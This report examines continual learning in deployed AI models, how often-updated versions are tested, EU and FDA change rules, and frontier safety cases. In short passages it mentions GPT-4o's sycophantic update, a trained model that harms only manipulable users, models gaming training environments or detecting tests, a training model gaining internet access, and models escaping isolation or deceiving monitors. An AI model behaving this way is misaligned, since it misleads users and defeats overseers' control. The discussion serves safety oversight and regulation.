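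That would take a lot of text, since an agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would accumulate about 25 million in 125 working days. Written memory is the more practical version of the idea because it condenses experience into short notes that the agent can look up.

Xiong and Tan give several reasons to leave a model's weights unchanged. A company may have access to a model only through a paid service, training is expensive, and repeated updates can make a model unstable. Tablan and colleagues add that every new set of weights needs another round of evaluation and safety testing.

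Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory systems, tested written memory on 97 simulated banking tasks. The agent could search about 700 policy documents in every condition. It tried each task four times, and after a failure it received the correct sequence of actions once and wrote a general rule from it. Averaged over all attempts, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without memory to 17.0% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, it reached 10.3%.

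The rules also worked for a model that hadn't written them. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks when it read the memory Sonnet had built, more than it solved with its own. A rule about when a bank waives a fee is useful to any agent that can follow it. The result doesn't contradict EASE, which tested the models that choose skills.

*From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from a system that turns repeated successes into skills without training. An agent with the system solved 53.8% of software engineering tasks and 47% of maths problems, compared with 38.5% and 30% for a plain agent. Some of the researchers also work for a memory company.

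Memory helped the agents in the banking experiment, but having the right rule in memory was often not enough. The agents met the same tasks four times and received perfectly reliable feedback. Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had been given the correct actions after each earlier failure, and Sonnet failed 49. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once.

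MetaClaw's results show the same pattern. Skills alone left Kimi's file results on Part I at 2.0%, and weight training raised them to 16.5%. On ALFWorld, with ReSkill's four-billion-parameter model, methods that revised memory without training reached at most 53.6%, while training without skills reached 75.3%. A stronger model might need less training to follow its notes, but Sonnet's failures suggest that the problem doesn't disappear quickly as models improve.

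Patel objects more generally that a context can't keep growing forever as each user and each month adds to it, and he thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. He also repeats a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when people use it with long ones. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computation goes to serving users, and considers it a waste that the models learn nothing from this work. Periodic retraining would also meet this objection, as it would the case that Behdin and colleagues make for continual learning.

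OpenClaw-RL provides the most direct comparison of memory and training, and the two performed equally well when each user had a separate model. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tablan and colleagues tested whether what the agent had learned helped with unfamiliar kinds of tasks, where Patel expects weight updates to matter most.

In ReSkill, He and colleagues trained a policy on ALFWorld while its skills changed, then froze its weights and moved it to science experiments in another simulated world. It improved there by revising only its skills, while the other methods they tested stayed near zero. A developer could therefore compromise by training a model before release to make good use of new skills, then letting only the skills change while people use it.

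## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

A company that updates its model after release has to decide how thoroughly to test each new version. Cursor ran evaluation suites on every new version of Composer, about once every five hours. A full safety evaluation, in which specialists look for dangerous abilities and try to make the model misbehave, can take much longer. At Cursor's pace, a company would ship about 33 newer versions during a week-long evaluation.

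The company could instead run a full evaluation of every version and release only those that passed. New versions would still come out every five hours, but each would be a week old, and about 34 evaluations would be running at any time. Composer's live training could not work this way, because it needs users' reactions to the newest version. Most teams that update this often would have to combine quick tests with occasional full ones.

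### What the cheaper checks miss

Quick tests on every version can catch sudden failures, but only in behaviors the team already tests for. For GPT-4o's April 2025 update, those tests did not include sycophancy. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a team uses 20 independent measures and each flags a harmless version 1% of the time, about 18% of harmless versions get flagged. With a new version every five hours, that is nearly one false alarm a day. Less sensitive tests would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

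A team can also run a full test after a set amount of change, for example whenever the average KL divergence from the last fully tested version passes a limit. But the average can stay low even when the model changes a lot in rare cases. If an update affects only 0.1% of prompts, and the divergence on those is 10, the average is just 0.01. Williams and colleagues trained a model that behaved harmfully only towards the 2% of users it could manipulate, and an average could hide a change like that.

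In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. Suppose this group has 50,000 conversations in five hours. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about five times, but a fault ten times rarer has a 61% chance of not appearing. Someone also has to recognise the fault, and harm that builds up over weeks won't show in five hours.

If testing misses a fault, the company can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But if the company starts a week-long evaluation every week, its latest fully tested version is between one and two weeks old, and returning to it discards 34 to 67 updates. Rollouts from the faulty versions also stay in the training data unless the company removes them.

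### Drift that passes every comparison

A model can get much worse without any single update looking bad. Suppose it completes 90% of its tasks, and every update lowers the true rate by 0.2 percentage points. The team runs each candidate and its predecessor on 1,000 fresh tasks each, and blocks the candidate if it scores more than three points lower. The table shows how likely the team is to block the latest candidate, assuming it released all the earlier ones.

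| Updates so far | True success rate | Blocked if compared with the previous version | Blocked if compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 2% | 7% |
| 15 | 87.0% | 3% | 50% |
| 33 | 83.4% | 5% | 99% |

The gate would also block about 1% of candidates that were no worse than their predecessors, so the team could not conclude from an occasional block that anything was wrong. Comparing candidates with the original would probably reveal the decline within a few days.

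But the original becomes a poor standard as users' tasks and wishes change. If the team replaces that standard every month, the model can lose almost three points a month without the comparison reliably detecting it. The team therefore also needs a fixed minimum score, though this protects only what the test measures.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Another approach is to restrict the updates, but capping the size of each one doesn't prevent drift. If each of 33 updates moves the weights by 0.1 units, the total distance is about 0.6 units when the directions are random but 3.3 units when every update moves in the same direction. DeepMind's moving anchor had the same limitation.

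Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead measures distance from fixed earlier weights. It adds a penalty of the form

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the training loss, where θᵢ* is the earlier value of a weight, Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered to the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered little can still change freely.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether such methods also preserve safety limits. One of their simulated robots has to run without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second, and every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back. The policy has to adapt to the damage, stay under the speed limit and retain the ability to run with both legs. Existing methods generally couldn't both stay within the safety limits and avoid forgetting. Penalties on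 weight changes, including two new variants of EWC, helped only partly.

Under the formal definition, the policy must score within a tolerance ε of the best policy found for each earlier task. This reference is fixed, so small losses can't add up to more than ε. But the experiments covered only abrupt changes whose timing the system knew, so slow drift remains untested. The safety limits also applied on average, so a policy could break them occasionally.

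### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses continued learning in its rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The rules would not normally cover a Go program or a code-completion tool.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" this risk in systems that keep learning. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one college. The employer hires few of them, so the tool rarely receives evidence that they would have done well. If the provider retrains it on past hiring decisions, the scores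 may fall further. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which matters for any system that learns from its users.

Before release, a provider has to show in a conformity assessment that its system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" after release requires a new assessment. The Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

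Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider decided on it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, online learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Suppose a provider retrains its hiring tool every month and has promised to keep the difference in accuracy between men and women to at most three percentage points. If the difference starts at one point and grows by 0.4 points a month, it passes the limit in the sixth month, although no single month's change looks serious. The exception therefore guards against slow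 drift if the provider has set suitable limits.

CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the initial assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider also carries out that assessment itself, without an outside body. A provider could set wide limits for later changes and then make large changes without a new assessment.

A change within the limits can also cause problems in another system. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that rates patients' risk before surgery, and another company's alarm system uses the rating to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. The first company retrains its software on newer patients, as planned, and the ratings become more accurate. But the alarm system was validated with the old ratings, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

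CERRE lists revised system prompts, new tools and altered safety filters among the changes that may affect compliance, so a provider that freezes the weights and updates only the strategy layer may still need a new assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This saves less testing with a neural network, because an update can change many behaviours at once. CERRE's report received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though it says they are not responsible for its contents.

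### When the EU rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The amendment did not postpone Article 43, but that article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them start on the later dates.

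Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their designs later change significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their designs don't change. It is unclear whether hundreds of small weight updates would together count as a significant design change. In June 2026, when CERRE published its report, the Commission was still working on guidelines for substantial modifications.

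### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets companies settle changes in advance. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device contain three parts:

- the modifications the manufacturer plans to make
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
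- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI medical device when the manufacturer applies to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. According to the National Law Review, the first version of the guidance is dated December 4, 2024 and the latest August 18, 2025.

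Suppose a company makes software that looks for cancer in lung scans. It plans to retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanners and test each version on 2,000 fresh images, 100 of which show cancer. It would release a version only if that version found at least 92 of the cancers. A version that finds only 90% of cancers on average would still pass about a third of the time. If the company tried four such versions, each on fresh images, there would be an almost 80% chance that at least one passed. A plan therefore needs a large enough test and a limit on repeated attempts. Collecting new images with confirmed diagnoses also takes time, so updates every few hours would rarely be practical.

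It is unclear how many authorised devices learn while in use. Counting the devices with change plans would not answer this, because a manufacturer can use such a plan to retrain its software occasionally, keeping it fixed in between.

Under both FDA and EU rules, later versions of a model are compared with limits set before release, but an outside body doesn't always check those limits. The FDA reviews the plan for a medical device, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU can assess its own plan.

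### What triggers a new test of a frontier model

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have their own safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies typically scheduled evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

Under its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supported testing this often because the ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model's risks might change over a threefold increase or less.

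A trigger based on doubling training compute suits large training runs but not live updates. If each update used 0.01% as much compute as the original training, doubling the total would take 10,000 updates, or almost six years at one update every five hours. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic probably did not double its training compute either.

Frontier developers also face newer legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk assessments cover models deployed externally and some internal uses, where the danger is that a model could get around human oversight.

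Regulators also have to decide how much a covered model can change before it needs another assessment. If a rule applies only to new or substantially modified models, a model could change a lot through small updates without being reassessed, because no single update would be substantial. Regulators could close this gap by counting all changes since the last full assessment together and setting a maximum time between assessments. The time limit would matter most, since a team may underestimate how much its model has changed.

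### Safety cases during training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes applying the idea earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

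OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning them. The AI Act, by contrast, generally excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

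The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the initial guidelines:

- penalise models that exploit flaws in their training environments
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress
- use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for ways out of the isolated environments in which models train
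- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- monitor runs live, and pause them automatically before a misaligned action causes harm

A training run can produce a new version of the model every few minutes, so a week-long evaluation would finish thousands of versions behind. Pausing for a week of testing after every week of training would double the length of the run. Isolating and monitoring the model partly avoids this problem. A safety argument based on these measures can cover many versions because it depends less on how each one behaves. It would no longer hold if a later version could escape isolation or deceive the monitors, so the developer has to keep testing the safeguards with its strongest models.

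OpenAI halted training of its most capable models because one had gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on October 1 with additional safeguards. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and begun requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

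This sequence is harder to apply to a model that learns from its users, as Composer did, because training and public use happen at the same time. OpenAI now believes frontier training should happen without live internet access, but a coding agent in public use may need the internet to do its work. A developer could keep the machines that compute the updates offline and train on recorded interactions. The newest version would still have to act outside the isolated environment to produce the next recordings, possibly before anyone had fully tested it.
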